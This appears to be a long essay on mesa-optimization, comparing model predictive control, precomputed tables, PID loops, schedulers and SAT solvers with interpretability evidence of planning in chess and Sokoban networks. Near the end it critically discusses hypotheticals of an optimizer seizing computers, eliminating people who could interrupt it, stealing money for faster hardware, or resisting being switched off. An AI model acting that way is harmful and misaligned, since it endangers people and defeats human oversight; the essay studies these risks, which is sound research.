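An engineer could put this rule in one box and the solver in another. Both return −0.5 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 4, and they agree at every other level too, apart from rounding. Someone who saw only the measured levels and the pump commands could not tell them apart. Timing the responses might reveal the difference, and opening the boxes would. The rule is a proportional controller with a gain of one half, capped at the pump's limit. Its box contains no cost function, tank model or candidates, so only the solver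 is an optimizer under the search definition.

The two boxes also fail in the same way. If a steady inflow adds 0.3 centimetres every minute, both let the level settle 0.6 centimetres above the target, where the pump removes as much as flows in. The solver finds the best answer for its model, but the model leaves out the inflow. An integral controller, which does no searching, would bring the level back to the target. MPC can too, if it estimates the inflow, includes it in the model and penalizes changes in pumping instead of pumping itself.

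Precomputation works for many systems besides a single tank. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002), Bemporad, Morari and colleagues showed how to compute the whole control law in advance when the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the limits are linear. Engineers call this method explicit MPC. The resulting law is always piecewise linear, meaning that the plant's possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries, and one linear formula gives the best move within each region.

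To build the table, a computer picks a state, solves the optimization problem there, and records which limits the best plan runs into. As long as those limits stay the same, the best move changes linearly with the state. The computer derives the formula for that move, finds the region where it holds, and repeats the process in neighboring regions until it has covered all the states the engineer cares about. The finished controller only has to find which region the current state is in and evaluate the formula stored there, which gives exactly the command the solver would have given.

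Hubinger and colleagues would not count this table as an optimizer, because they say a model that stores the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. The search that produced the table ended before the table was used, as with the bottle cap.

That position is consistent, but it complicates counting the optimizers in engineering. A factory that replaced its small MPC solvers with tables would contain fewer optimizers, even though its valves and pumps moved as before. The count would depend partly on the speed and memory of the factory's chips. If a solver's behaviour were dangerous, the behaviour of the table that replaced it would be just as dangerous.

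### Whether a table can always replace a solver

A defender of the search definition can reply that the equivalence holds only for small problems. Each move in a plan can be at the lower limit, at the upper limit or between them. A plan of ten moves therefore allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and each could need its own formula, whereas the solver uses the same short program to plan one move or ten.

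For the water tank, only 21 of the 59,049 combinations ever occur, because when the level is too high, the best plan always pumps out at the full rate for some number of minutes, perhaps none, and then eases off. The controller needs only the first move of each plan, and three formulas are enough to compute it, as in the one-minute problem.

Precomputing the controller is much harder for plants with several interacting variables. The number of regions typically grows exponentially with the number of limits, and explicit MPC is convenient mainly for problems with one or two inputs, short horizons and no more than about ten state variables. For large problems, the solver may be the only version anyone can build. This supports the claim that good solutions contain optimizers, since open-ended problems are presumably large. But it doesn't explain why a small solver should count as an optimizer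 when a small table with the same outputs does not.

A better reply is that the solver can optimize a new objective. Suppose the tank's owner decides that missing the target matters four times as much as pumping, so the cost becomes u² + 4(x + u)². With one number changed, the solver returns −0.8 at x = 1, while the box with the stored rule still returns −0.5 until someone redoes the algebra. Engineers can make the target level an input to a table, so that an operator can change it without a rebuild. But in standard explicit MPC they cannot do the same with the cost weights or the plant model, so changing either means rebuilding the table.

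This is a real difference between the boxes, and an outsider could detect it by changing the cost as well as the water level. It isn't a difference in whether they search, though. A third box could store the weight w on missing the target and calculate

u = −w·x/(1 + w)

clipped to the pump's limits. It accepts a new weight as easily as the solver does and returns the same answer, without trying any candidates. The same is possible on a larger scale. If an MPC problem has a quadratic cost and no limits, the best plan is the solution of a set of linear equations, and Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method from school algebra, finds it in a fixed number of operations.

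Commenters on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* discussed whether elimination is a search. Vendrov thought it strange to call it one, since the method evaluates no possibilities on the way to its answer. Another participant, evidently Wentworth, uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it. He pointed out that people solving hard problems spend little time comparing complete solutions and much more on subproblems and analogies, which he would still call search. A third reader objected that lookup tables would then count too. The reply was that the definition excludes methods that fit only a few problems.

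Wentworth's usage fits the definition's purpose better. Hubinger and colleagues care about search because it can let a system behave well in situations nobody prepared it for, and elimination can do that as well as trial and error can. Whether the device works out its answer from a stated objective when the situation arises therefore matters much more than how many candidates it compares. But this usage is also vague, because someone has to decide how broad a class of problems the device must handle. The third box, for example, handles any weight w, but only for this one tank.

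### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, uses terms from statistics to distinguish the two approaches. Direct optimization calculates a response to each new situation. Millidge's examples include MPC and the tree search in game-playing programs. Amortised optimization starts with a collection of situations and good responses to them, and fits a function that maps situations directly to responses. Building the collection and fitting the function may take a lot of work, but each later use takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

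Explicit MPC resembles amortised optimization because it also does the heavy computation in advance. But its table is exact, while a function fitted to examples may be wrong on inputs the examples don't cover. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on the solver's answers, but only for a tank that is 2 to 6 centimetres too full. The right answer is always −1, so the network might learn to output −1 for every input. It would then start to empty a tank that is already at its target, where the solver returns 0.

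Millidge expects the two kinds to carry different risks. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. A chess program that searches needs only the rules of the game and a great deal of computation, while an amortised one would have to see millions of games. An amortised system's behaviour in new circumstances depends on how well its fitted function generalizes, which Millidge thinks will keep it closer to its earlier behaviour. That may make it safer, but repeating old behaviour in a new situation can also do harm, as with the network that empties the tank.

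Many systems combine the two forms. The Go program AlphaGo searches over moves, using trained networks to suggest promising ones and judge positions. According to Millidge, cognitive science research finds that people also combine them, acting mostly from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they can concentrate. Millidge therefore treats the pure forms as tools for thinking about a system, and expects advanced AI to be a mixture in which the amortised part is larger.

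Training a network is amortised optimization, but Millidge doesn't rule out that the result could be a direct optimizer. For some problems, the best way to find a good response may be to solve the problem on the spot. A network fitted to enough examples might learn to do that, becoming a mesa-optimizer that the engineer didn't ask for.

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues use the compression argument to explain why we might expect this. Training methods tend to favour simple models, and a search procedure can represent a complicated policy compactly. Their example is a program that must get through one long maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general method for finding paths through mazes fits in a few lines. So a strong enough preference for short programs could produce a program that solves any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

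Model predictive control (MPC) gives a checkable example of the same saving. The solver stores a model, a cost function and some limits, from which it can generate every entry in a precomputed table that might have thousands of regions.

A related argument begins from the variety of situations a system has to face. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total and has to prepare a model for N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend all of P on tuning the model's responses, which gives each situation P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) bits on giving the model a search procedure that supplies x bits of its own whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

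(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and a search procedure uses 400 of it to provide 20 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, while the model with search gets 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the model with search gets 6 + 20 = 26. Search does better once there are enough situations, because the procedure has to be learned only once and works in all of them.

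This is perhaps the best support for limiting the claim about optimizers to open-ended problems, which by definition have no fixed list of situations. But the calculation depends heavily on assuming that every situation needs a different policy. The water tank, for example, can start at infinitely many levels, but three formulas handle them all. Hubinger and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

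They also list several things that work against search. A penalty on running time would favour responses worked out in advance, as would the usual practice of spending far more computation on training a model than on any single use of it. Training improves a model through small changes, so it can reach a search procedure only if the unfinished versions along the way are already useful. The best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time did search, but their designers had written the search in by hand.

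### Vendrov's reply

Vendrov accepts that search makes for short programs but denies that the training of modern networks selects for short programs. The usual measure of a program's complexity is its length, which ignores running time. As an extreme example, a program that shuffles a list at random until it is in order may be the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this habit leads people to expect search where it has no advantage.

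Training a neural network is a different kind of problem because the network's size is fixed from the start. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the settings that give the best approximate answers within those limits. If the network evaluated candidates, each one would use computation that could have gone toward a better rule, and a shorter description would give the network no advantage. Vendrov suggests that the result might be a loose bundle of rules of thumb, or something else that people have no good intuitions about.

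Engineers face the same trade-off with MPC. They use the table, which is the longer program, when a cheap chip has to respond quickly and there is enough memory. When the table is too large for the memory, they use the solver. So tight resource limits favor a rule over search only if a good enough rule fits in the available space, and for most hard problems nobody knows how large such a rule would have to be.

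The post concedes that its argument applies only to search, so training might still produce a controller that compares the present state with a desired one, as a thermostat does. It also concedes that search might work better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in mazes that change at random. It adds that evolution was under pressure to produce compact designs, because a genome has to describe a whole brain in relatively little space. Present training methods lack this pressure, which weakens the analogy with human beings, the usual example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer. Wentworth replied with two further arguments for search, which Vendrov notes in the post: some rules of thumb help with a very wide range of problems, and search has a recursive structure.

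One commenter thought Vendrov should give an example of something as capable as a person that doesn't search, and doubted that a bundle of rules could build a steam engine. Vendrov replied that much of people's success comes from language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge over generations. He also gave the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II very well but probably doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, considers tens of thousands of positions per move. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, the part that suggests moves. Used alone, it probably doesn't search, but it was trained to imitate the results of a search, which makes it the amortised counterpart of the table in explicit MPC.

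Both sides of this exchange reason from what training ought to favour, without measuring anything. Their conclusions depend on how strongly training favours short descriptions, and they disagree about that. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks and found planning in some of them, which is better evidence than either argument.

### What prediction achieved on a four-tank plant

The benefit of planning ahead is easier to measure. In *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System*, Christensen, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) tested PID control against two kinds of MPC on a laboratory plant with four water tanks and two pumps. Two of the tanks drain into the two below them, and the controller must keep the lower tanks at set levels that change from time to time. This is difficult because each pump sends only about a third of its water directly into one lower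 tank. The rest passes through the upper tank on the other side and reaches the other lower tank after a delay.

The PID system had two separate loops, each running one pump according to the level in one lower tank. Both MPC systems planned the two pumps together every five seconds, looking ahead 160 steps, or about 13 minutes. The solver therefore chose 320 numbers each time and applied the first two. The cost function penalized distance from the target levels and changes in the pumping rates. The linear version used a straight-line approximation of the tanks. The nonlinear version used a fuller model, in which a tank drains faster the deeper the water is. Both versions also estimated unknown inflows, which removes the steady error that the simple tank controller had.

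On the physical plant, each system ran once through the same sequence of targets. The MPC systems received the future targets in advance, while the PID loops only reacted to the current ones. Christensen and colleagues then simulated the plant and repeated the comparison with and without the advance information. The table gives the average squared distance from the targets, so lower numbers are better:

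| Controller | Physical plant, MPC has future targets | Simulation, MPC has future targets | Simulation, MPC has current targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 9.06 | 14.21 | 14.21 |
| Linear MPC | 1.64 | 2.23 | 18.69 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 1.42 | 1.94 | 17.19 |

With advance information about target changes, both MPC systems tracked the targets far better than PID, because they could start to fill or drain a tank before its target changed. Without that information, the linear version's error was about 31 per cent higher than PID's, and the nonlinear version's was about 21 per cent higher.

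The MPC systems pumped much more smoothly than the PID loops. On the physical plant, the average squared change in pumping rate was 249 for PID, 12 for linear MPC and 29 for nonlinear MPC. When a target changed, the PID loops tended to switch the pumps from one limit to the other, which moves water quickly but wears out equipment. The MPC systems also pumped more smoothly in the simulation without future targets, which may partly explain their poorer tracking there.

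Two further simulations held the targets constant and disturbed the tanks instead. After large, sudden changes in the inflow to the upper tanks, the tracking error was 1.05 for PID, 0.67 for linear MPC and 0.56 for nonlinear MPC. Under continual random disturbances, all three had errors between 0.26 and 0.30.

These numbers come from one plant and one tuning of each controller. Christensen and colleagues tuned the PID loops with a standard formula and the MPC systems by trial and error, and they acknowledge that other settings might have changed the results. They also point out that their measures of success favour MPC, whose cost function contains the same quantities. That makes the PID loops' better tracking in the simulation without future targets more impressive. PID systems can also include elements that act on advance information, but none in this comparison did.

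The experiment compares planning with reacting, which is not quite the same as comparing search with no search, because a table computed in advance for the linear controller would have given the pumps the same commands and earned the same scores. But the controller plans 320 moves, each of which can be at either limit or in between, so the table could have up to 3³²⁰ cases, a number with 153 digits. Even if only a tiny fraction of them occurred, the table could be far too large to build, whereas the solver produced a new plan every five seconds.

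## Testing learned controllers for internal search

An engineer can find out whether a tank controller searches by reading its program. A trained neural network has no readable program, only weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted. Watching its outputs won't settle the question either, as the tank's solver and stored rule showed. Researchers therefore study the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

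### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose a network steers a robot through a building, and a researcher suspects that the activations already contain a route while the robot is still in the lobby. The researcher records the activations in the lobby over thousands of runs, notes which staircase the robot later took, and trains a probe to predict the staircase. Researchers usually keep probes very simple so that the probes can't compute the route themselves. They also run a baseline, such as a probe that uses only the network's input. If the baseline does equally well, researchers learn little about the network from the result.

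A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses it. For example, they can replace the activations for "east staircase" with those for "west staircase" and watch where the robot goes. They can also set activations to zero or copy them from a run on a slightly different input. Because almost any large disturbance will affect behaviour somehow, they compare the results with those of random changes of a similar size.

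A plan that passes both tests is not enough to meet the definition of search, which also requires candidates, evaluation and a represented objective. For example, a fixed rule could output the next five moves without generating any alternatives.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both tools to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a hand-written search with a neural network that suggests moves. They studied only the network, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

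In many of these puzzles, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player's second move is decisive. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's second move would land. In a middle layer, it cut the probability of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. A probe predicted the second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

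So the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the activations for the later move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. This is evidence that the network represents candidate lines and compares them to some extent. Neither study located an objective, and Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from "sophisticated pattern matching".

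In a follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network doesn't always act on its look-ahead. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each earlier layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but a different move, usually a quieter one, had replaced it by the final layer. The future moves were still present in the activations and still affected the output. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

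When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. The look-ahead therefore competes with a learned preference for safe play. The network also fits the definition of search less well when it chooses a move that is worse by its own estimate.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

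Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one move can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works, and they gave it no planning routine either. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times. Each run is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the grid.

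Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square, but it did far better than baseline probes that received the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

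To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level the long way round. They tried 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did:

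| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success varied widely among the random patterns, so the modest gap for boxes in layer 1 is weaker evidence than the large one in layer 3.

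Extra computing time improved the plans. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. With each tick, the arrows matched the player's later moves more closely. The network began to solve more levels with extra time at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans reliably. A search would behave like this, but so would any process that settles gradually, such as an integral controller.

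These experiments establish that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it generates and evaluates candidates consists of individual examples. In some, several routes grow at once, and in others, the arrows first trace an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They did not look for an objective represented in the network.

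### How the network extends a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network of the same design that had trained for two billion moves on Sokoban levels. They could read its plan without probes. The network has three layers with 32 numbers per square in each, making 96 "channels", and most of these have a recognizable meaning. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

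They classed 59 of the channels as path channels, which store planned routes. Erasing what these had carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 of them picked at random still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the player take a different action from the one the network was about to choose. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the channels for boxes and 53.2 per cent with those for the player. Edits based on probes worked 82.5 and 20.7 per cent of the time, respectively.

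The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets as possible ends of a route.
2. Small blocks of weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Where a route runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value. The kernels carry this value back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
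4. Where two routes for the same box conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then drew a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves. It did so in 48.9 per cent of cases in channels for moves coming soon, where negative values also serve other purposes. They report that a network of this design solves 4.7 per cent more levels if it processes the opening board ten times. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

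This is much better evidence of internal candidates. The network can represent two routes for one box before the box moves, whereas the integral controller had to try every value on a real heater. The competition between routes is a form of evaluation.

The objective is harder to identify. Targets add positive values to the path channels and obstacles add negative ones. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these values to an internal score for each action, and they conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. But the score differs from the reward used in training, which included a small penalty for every move. In one test they gave the network two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each ending two squares from the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route ended three squares from the target instead, the network chose the shorter one. The score doesn't account for length,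 and the network usually finds short routes because they connect sooner.

The goal of getting boxes to targets is therefore built into the weights that extend routes. An engineer could change the tank solver's cost function by editing one number, but Taufeeque and colleagues identify no comparable number in the network. The network meets the search definition if a goal spread over many weights counts as "explicitly represented", but not if the goal must be a separate score.

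### Could a stock of route fragments look like search?

A sceptic can explain much of this without search. Training might have filled the network with thousands of remembered fragments, such as "if a box stands in a corridor with a target at the far end, draw arrows along the corridor". A probe would find the arrows, and changing them would change the player's route because later parts of the network use them. Extra ticks would help if the fragments took time to fit together. Such a network would be close to Vendrov's loose bundle of rules of thumb, and the results of Bush and colleagues don't rule it out.

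The kernels make it less plausible that the network relies on stored routes. It applies the same weights at every square, so its fragments are single steps, which it has to assemble afresh in each level. Its failures on large grids also suggest that it builds routes this way. On levels with long zigzag corridors, it succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 and failed on bigger ones, because the values faded as the route grew. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 let it solve grids up to 25 by 25. Stronger weights would help a network that builds routes step by step, but they wouldn't give it routes it had never stored. The sceptic can still point to cases where a slight, irrelevant change to an obstacle altered the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

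A better test would control which levels the network is trained on. Researchers could leave out every level in which the obvious route is blocked far from the box, and then test the network on pairs of levels that look identical near the box. The obvious route would be open in one level of each pair and blocked by a distant wall in the other. A network that relies on remembered fragments should start the same way in both. A network that searches should avoid the blocked route and take more ticks when the wall is further away. Forcing the negative values to be positive should cause the searching network to fail mainly on the blocked levels.

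Another test is to change the game. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a chess network of 270 million weights this way. The network consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike those it had trained on. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it adapted its basic strategy but played worse than programs with an explicit search. That result doesn't show whether the network searches internally, because a network with a weak internal search would also lose to a program with a strong one.

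### The burden of proof for learned components

The argument from engineering depends on good machines being mostly free of optimizers. For a thermostat, a wiring diagram is enough to rule out search. For a trained network, the fact that nobody designed a search into it is only weak evidence that it doesn't search, since nobody designed one into the Sokoban network either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reports a theoretical result that training on suitably chosen worked examples can lead a transformer, the type of network used in Leela and in language models, to a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up. In this construction, a network with k layers looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 17 for seven.

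This doesn't mean that every capable network searches. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which networks did arithmetic with collections of rules of thumb instead of a general method. Networks may differ in whether they search, so researchers have to examine each one.

Failing to find search in a network is also weaker evidence of its absence than it may seem, because a probe can find only what its designer thought to test for, in a form the probe can read. Poor performance doesn't prove that search is absent either, since the chess network computed winning moves that it didn't play. A convincing negative result would require testing several features of search separately. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) offers a starting point by dividing Sokoban-style planning into eight claims, including that the network predicts several steps ahead and that it revises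 a plan when a route is blocked. Until someone has tested a network this way, a count of the optimizers in engineering should list it as unknown.

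## Solvers and schedulers: what the objective covers and how far ahead it looks

It takes experiments to find out whether a trained network searches, but many ordinary programs are explicitly written to search. These programs are optimizers under the search definition, yet few people would worry about one that plans a bakery's day, because of what its objective covers and how far ahead it looks.

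### Two programs that plainly search

A linear program asks for the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, within limits that are also weighted sums. Suppose that a bakery earns £30 on a batch of bread and £40 on a batch of cakes. A batch of bread takes one hour of oven time and one hour of labour, and a batch of cakes takes two hours of oven time and one of labour. The bakery has ten oven hours and seven labour hours a day. If it bakes x batches of bread and y batches of cakes, the problem is to

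maximize 30x + 40y, subject to x + 2y ≤ 10, x + y ≤ 7 and x, y ≥ 0

On a graph, the allowed plans fill a four-sided shape, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises.

| Bread (x) | Cakes (y) | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £0 |
| 0 | 5 | £200 |
| 4 | 3 | £240 |
| 7 | 0 | £210 |

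The method starts at the corner where the bakery bakes nothing. It can then move to five batches of cakes, and from there to four of bread and three of cakes. The plans at both neighbouring corners earn less, so the method stops. Because the shape has no dents, no other plan in it earns more.

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, looks for a way to make a list of yes-or-no conditions all true. Suppose that someone is planning a dinner under these conditions:

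- Ann or Ben comes.
- If Ben comes without Ann, Cara comes.
- Cara comes only if Ann does.
- Ann and Ben don't both come.
- Ben or Cara comes.
- Dev or Eve comes.

A modern solver might proceed as follows:

1. It guesses that Dev comes, which satisfies the last condition.
2. It guesses that Ann doesn't come. Then Ben must come, so Cara must come too, but Cara can't come without Ann.
3. It traces this contradiction back and finds that Ann's absence alone caused it. It adds "Ann comes" to the list as a new condition, called a learned clause.
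4. It backtracks. An older solver would undo only its latest guess. A modern one also undoes the guess about Dev, because the learned clause holds whatever Dev does.
5. With Ann coming, Ben stays at home and Cara comes. The solver guesses again that Dev comes, and every condition holds.

*G-RRM* (2026) describes how current solvers such as Glucose and CaDiCaL organize this process. They keep scores to decide which variable to guess next. They occasionally restart the search but keep the scores and the most useful learned clauses. To save memory, they delete clauses that have helped little.

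### Skalse's two senses of "optimizer"

In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), Joar Skalse, who worked on "Risks from Learned Optimization", distinguishes two meanings of the word. In one sense, an optimizer is a system that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a linear-program solver, a SAT solver or gradient descent. In the other, it is a system that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. A comment on the post, evidently by Demski, describes this as much the same distinction as the one between selection and control, but more sharply focused.

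A system can be an optimizer in either sense without being one in the other. If someone connects the bakery's solver to a video game so that its output presses the buttons, the solver won't steer the game toward any particular outcome unless that person designs the connection cleverly. Skalse's opposite example is a simple reinforcement learning program that uses a table to choose its actions. It learns to steer its game reliably but, he says, runs no optimization algorithm inside.

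One reader asked why a SAT solver should count as an optimizer, since it has no quantity to maximize or minimize. Skalse answered that many SAT solvers try to satisfy as many conditions as possible or to shorten the conditions. A solver that only branches and backtracks is an optimizer in a weaker sense, because it treats every solution as equally good.

Skalse uses the distinction to criticize a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that searches for a solution and also plans its search, including which areas to explore first and how to use the available computers. It might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that the passage begins with an optimizer in the first sense and ends with one in the second, without explaining the step. A program can be extremely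 good at organizing its own calculations without choosing its output for the effect on the world.

SAT solvers are evidence for his view. They manage their own search by choosing what to guess first, when to restart and what to keep in memory. When memory runs short, a solver deletes learned clauses. It can't buy more memory because that isn't one of the operations it chooses among, and a faster solver of the same design couldn't either.

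### Does the boundary leak?

Skalse anticipates the objection that a computer is part of the world, so the two senses differ only in whether the target lies inside the computer or outside it. He answers by comparing a machine that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well be the better solver, so the second is not simply a more powerful version of it.

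One commenter still disputed the reply, arguing that an algorithm runs only as physical activity in a machine, so every optimizer in the first sense is also one in the second. The commenter added that only engineering, which can fail, confines it to a small part of the world. Skalse accepted that the boundary might not hold in particular cases and said that people should examine each case carefully. Another reader replied that changing the environment is not the same as optimizing it. A running solver warms the room, for example, but it doesn't choose its steps to bring the room to any particular temperature.

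That second reader also described how a leak could happen. Suppose a program looks for other programs that would answer its question sooner. One candidate might make the circuits give off radio waves that reach a nearby router, steal money online and order faster hardware. Running it would serve the original program's objective, because the answer would arrive sooner. The reader proposed judging candidates by a fixed formula that estimates their speed, so that buying hardware wouldn't improve a candidate's score.

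Nobody reports a solver doing this, but the story helps show what a leak requires. The score must depend on something outside the computation, and some candidates must be able to affect it. A SAT solver meets neither condition. It checks an assignment against a formula, and no physical side effect can change whether the assignment satisfies the formula.

Training is a more plausible way for a solver to become an optimizer in the second sense. Another commenter agreed that a solver won't generally turn itself into one, but pointed out that gradient descent can change a system from outside. A network might be an optimizer only in the first sense early in training and become one in the second sense later.

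### One comparison over a queue

A scheduler's decisions take effect directly. An operating system's scheduler, for example, chooses which task the processor runs next. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, Linux began moving to the "earliest eligible virtual deadline first" (EEVDF) rule in version 6.6. The rule aims to give tasks of equal priority equal shares of processor time and lets tasks that need quick responses run sooner.

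For each task the scheduler records a "lag", the processor time the task was entitled to minus the time it received. *Completing the EEVDF scheduler* (2024), an article on the Linux news site LWN, follows three tasks that start together:

| | Lag of A | Lag of B | Lag of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| After A runs for 30 ms | −20 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| After B runs for 30 ms | −10 ms | −10 ms | 20 ms |

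Each task's share is 10 milliseconds in every 30, so after its turn A is 20 milliseconds over its share, and B and C are each 10 under. Lag works somewhat like the running total in an integral controller.

A task is eligible if its lag is zero or more. For each eligible task, the scheduler calculates a virtual deadline by adding the time left in the task's slice (the time it may run in one turn) to the time when it became eligible. It then runs the task with the earliest deadline. Suppose A's turn has ended, and B and C became eligible at the same time. If B has a slice of 3 milliseconds and C has one of 30, B's deadline is earlier, so B runs.

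On a literal reading, EEVDF performs a search. The eligible tasks are the candidates, and the score is the deadline, which the code calculates explicitly. But the deadline doesn't measure how well the scheduler is doing its job. The code never compares how fair or quick different orders of tasks would be. To do that, it would have to simulate different orders, and ten tasks can run in 3,628,800 of them. EEVDF's formula gives good results without this comparison.

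If picking the lowest number from a list is enough to make a device an optimizer, then a machine that calls the next ticket in a shop is one too. The search definition sets no minimum amount of searching, and it would need one to exclude such cases.

The scheduler's range of actions is also very small. Developers noticed that a task could get more than its share of processor time by sleeping briefly at the end of its slice, which erased its negative lag. Peter Zijlstra, a kernel developer, wrote a fix that keeps such a task in the queue until its lag is no longer negative. The scheduler could not have produced this fix, because it only chooses which task to run.

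### Choosing which power plants run

Power grids pose a much larger scheduling problem called unit commitment, which is deciding which generating units to connect in each hour, usually for the next 24 or 48 hours and sometimes for a week. Iowa State University's lecture notes *Unit Commitment* describe it as the basis of today's day-ahead electricity markets.

The problem is hard partly because starting a unit costs money. In one example from the notes, demand alternates between peaks, when units 1 and 2 must both run, and lulls, when unit 2 can manage alone. During a lull, the operator can keep unit 1 running, disconnect it but keep its boiler hot, or let the boiler cool and pay more to start it later. These are the total costs in dollars, including unit 2's:

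| Lull | Keep unit 1 running | Keep its boiler hot | Let its boiler cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, demand of 4 | 111.8 | 132 | 121 |
| 16 hours, demand of 4 | 298 | 352 | 300 |
| 18 hours, demand of 3 | 278.2 | 315 | 253.5 |

In the six-hour lull, running unit 2 alone costs $17 an hour, and running both units costs about $18.60. A program that minimized only the current hour's cost would disconnect unit 1 to save $1.60, and the operator would later pay $19 to restart it. A program that minimizes cost over the whole lull keeps unit 1 running. In the longest lull, when demand is also lower, this program lets unit 1's boiler cool.

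The full problem has an on-or-off variable for each unit in each hour, further variables for starting and stopping, and others for how much power each unit produces. The objective adds up the costs of running, producing, starting and stopping. The constraints require supply to match demand with some capacity in reserve, and they limit how fast each unit can change its output. They also prevent power lines from overloading, even if certain pieces of equipment fail. A simple inequality connects one hour to the next:

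zₜ ≤ zₜ₋₁ + yₜ

Here z is 1 if a unit is on and y is 1 if it starts in that hour. So a unit can be on only if it was already on the hour before or the schedule includes the cost of starting it.

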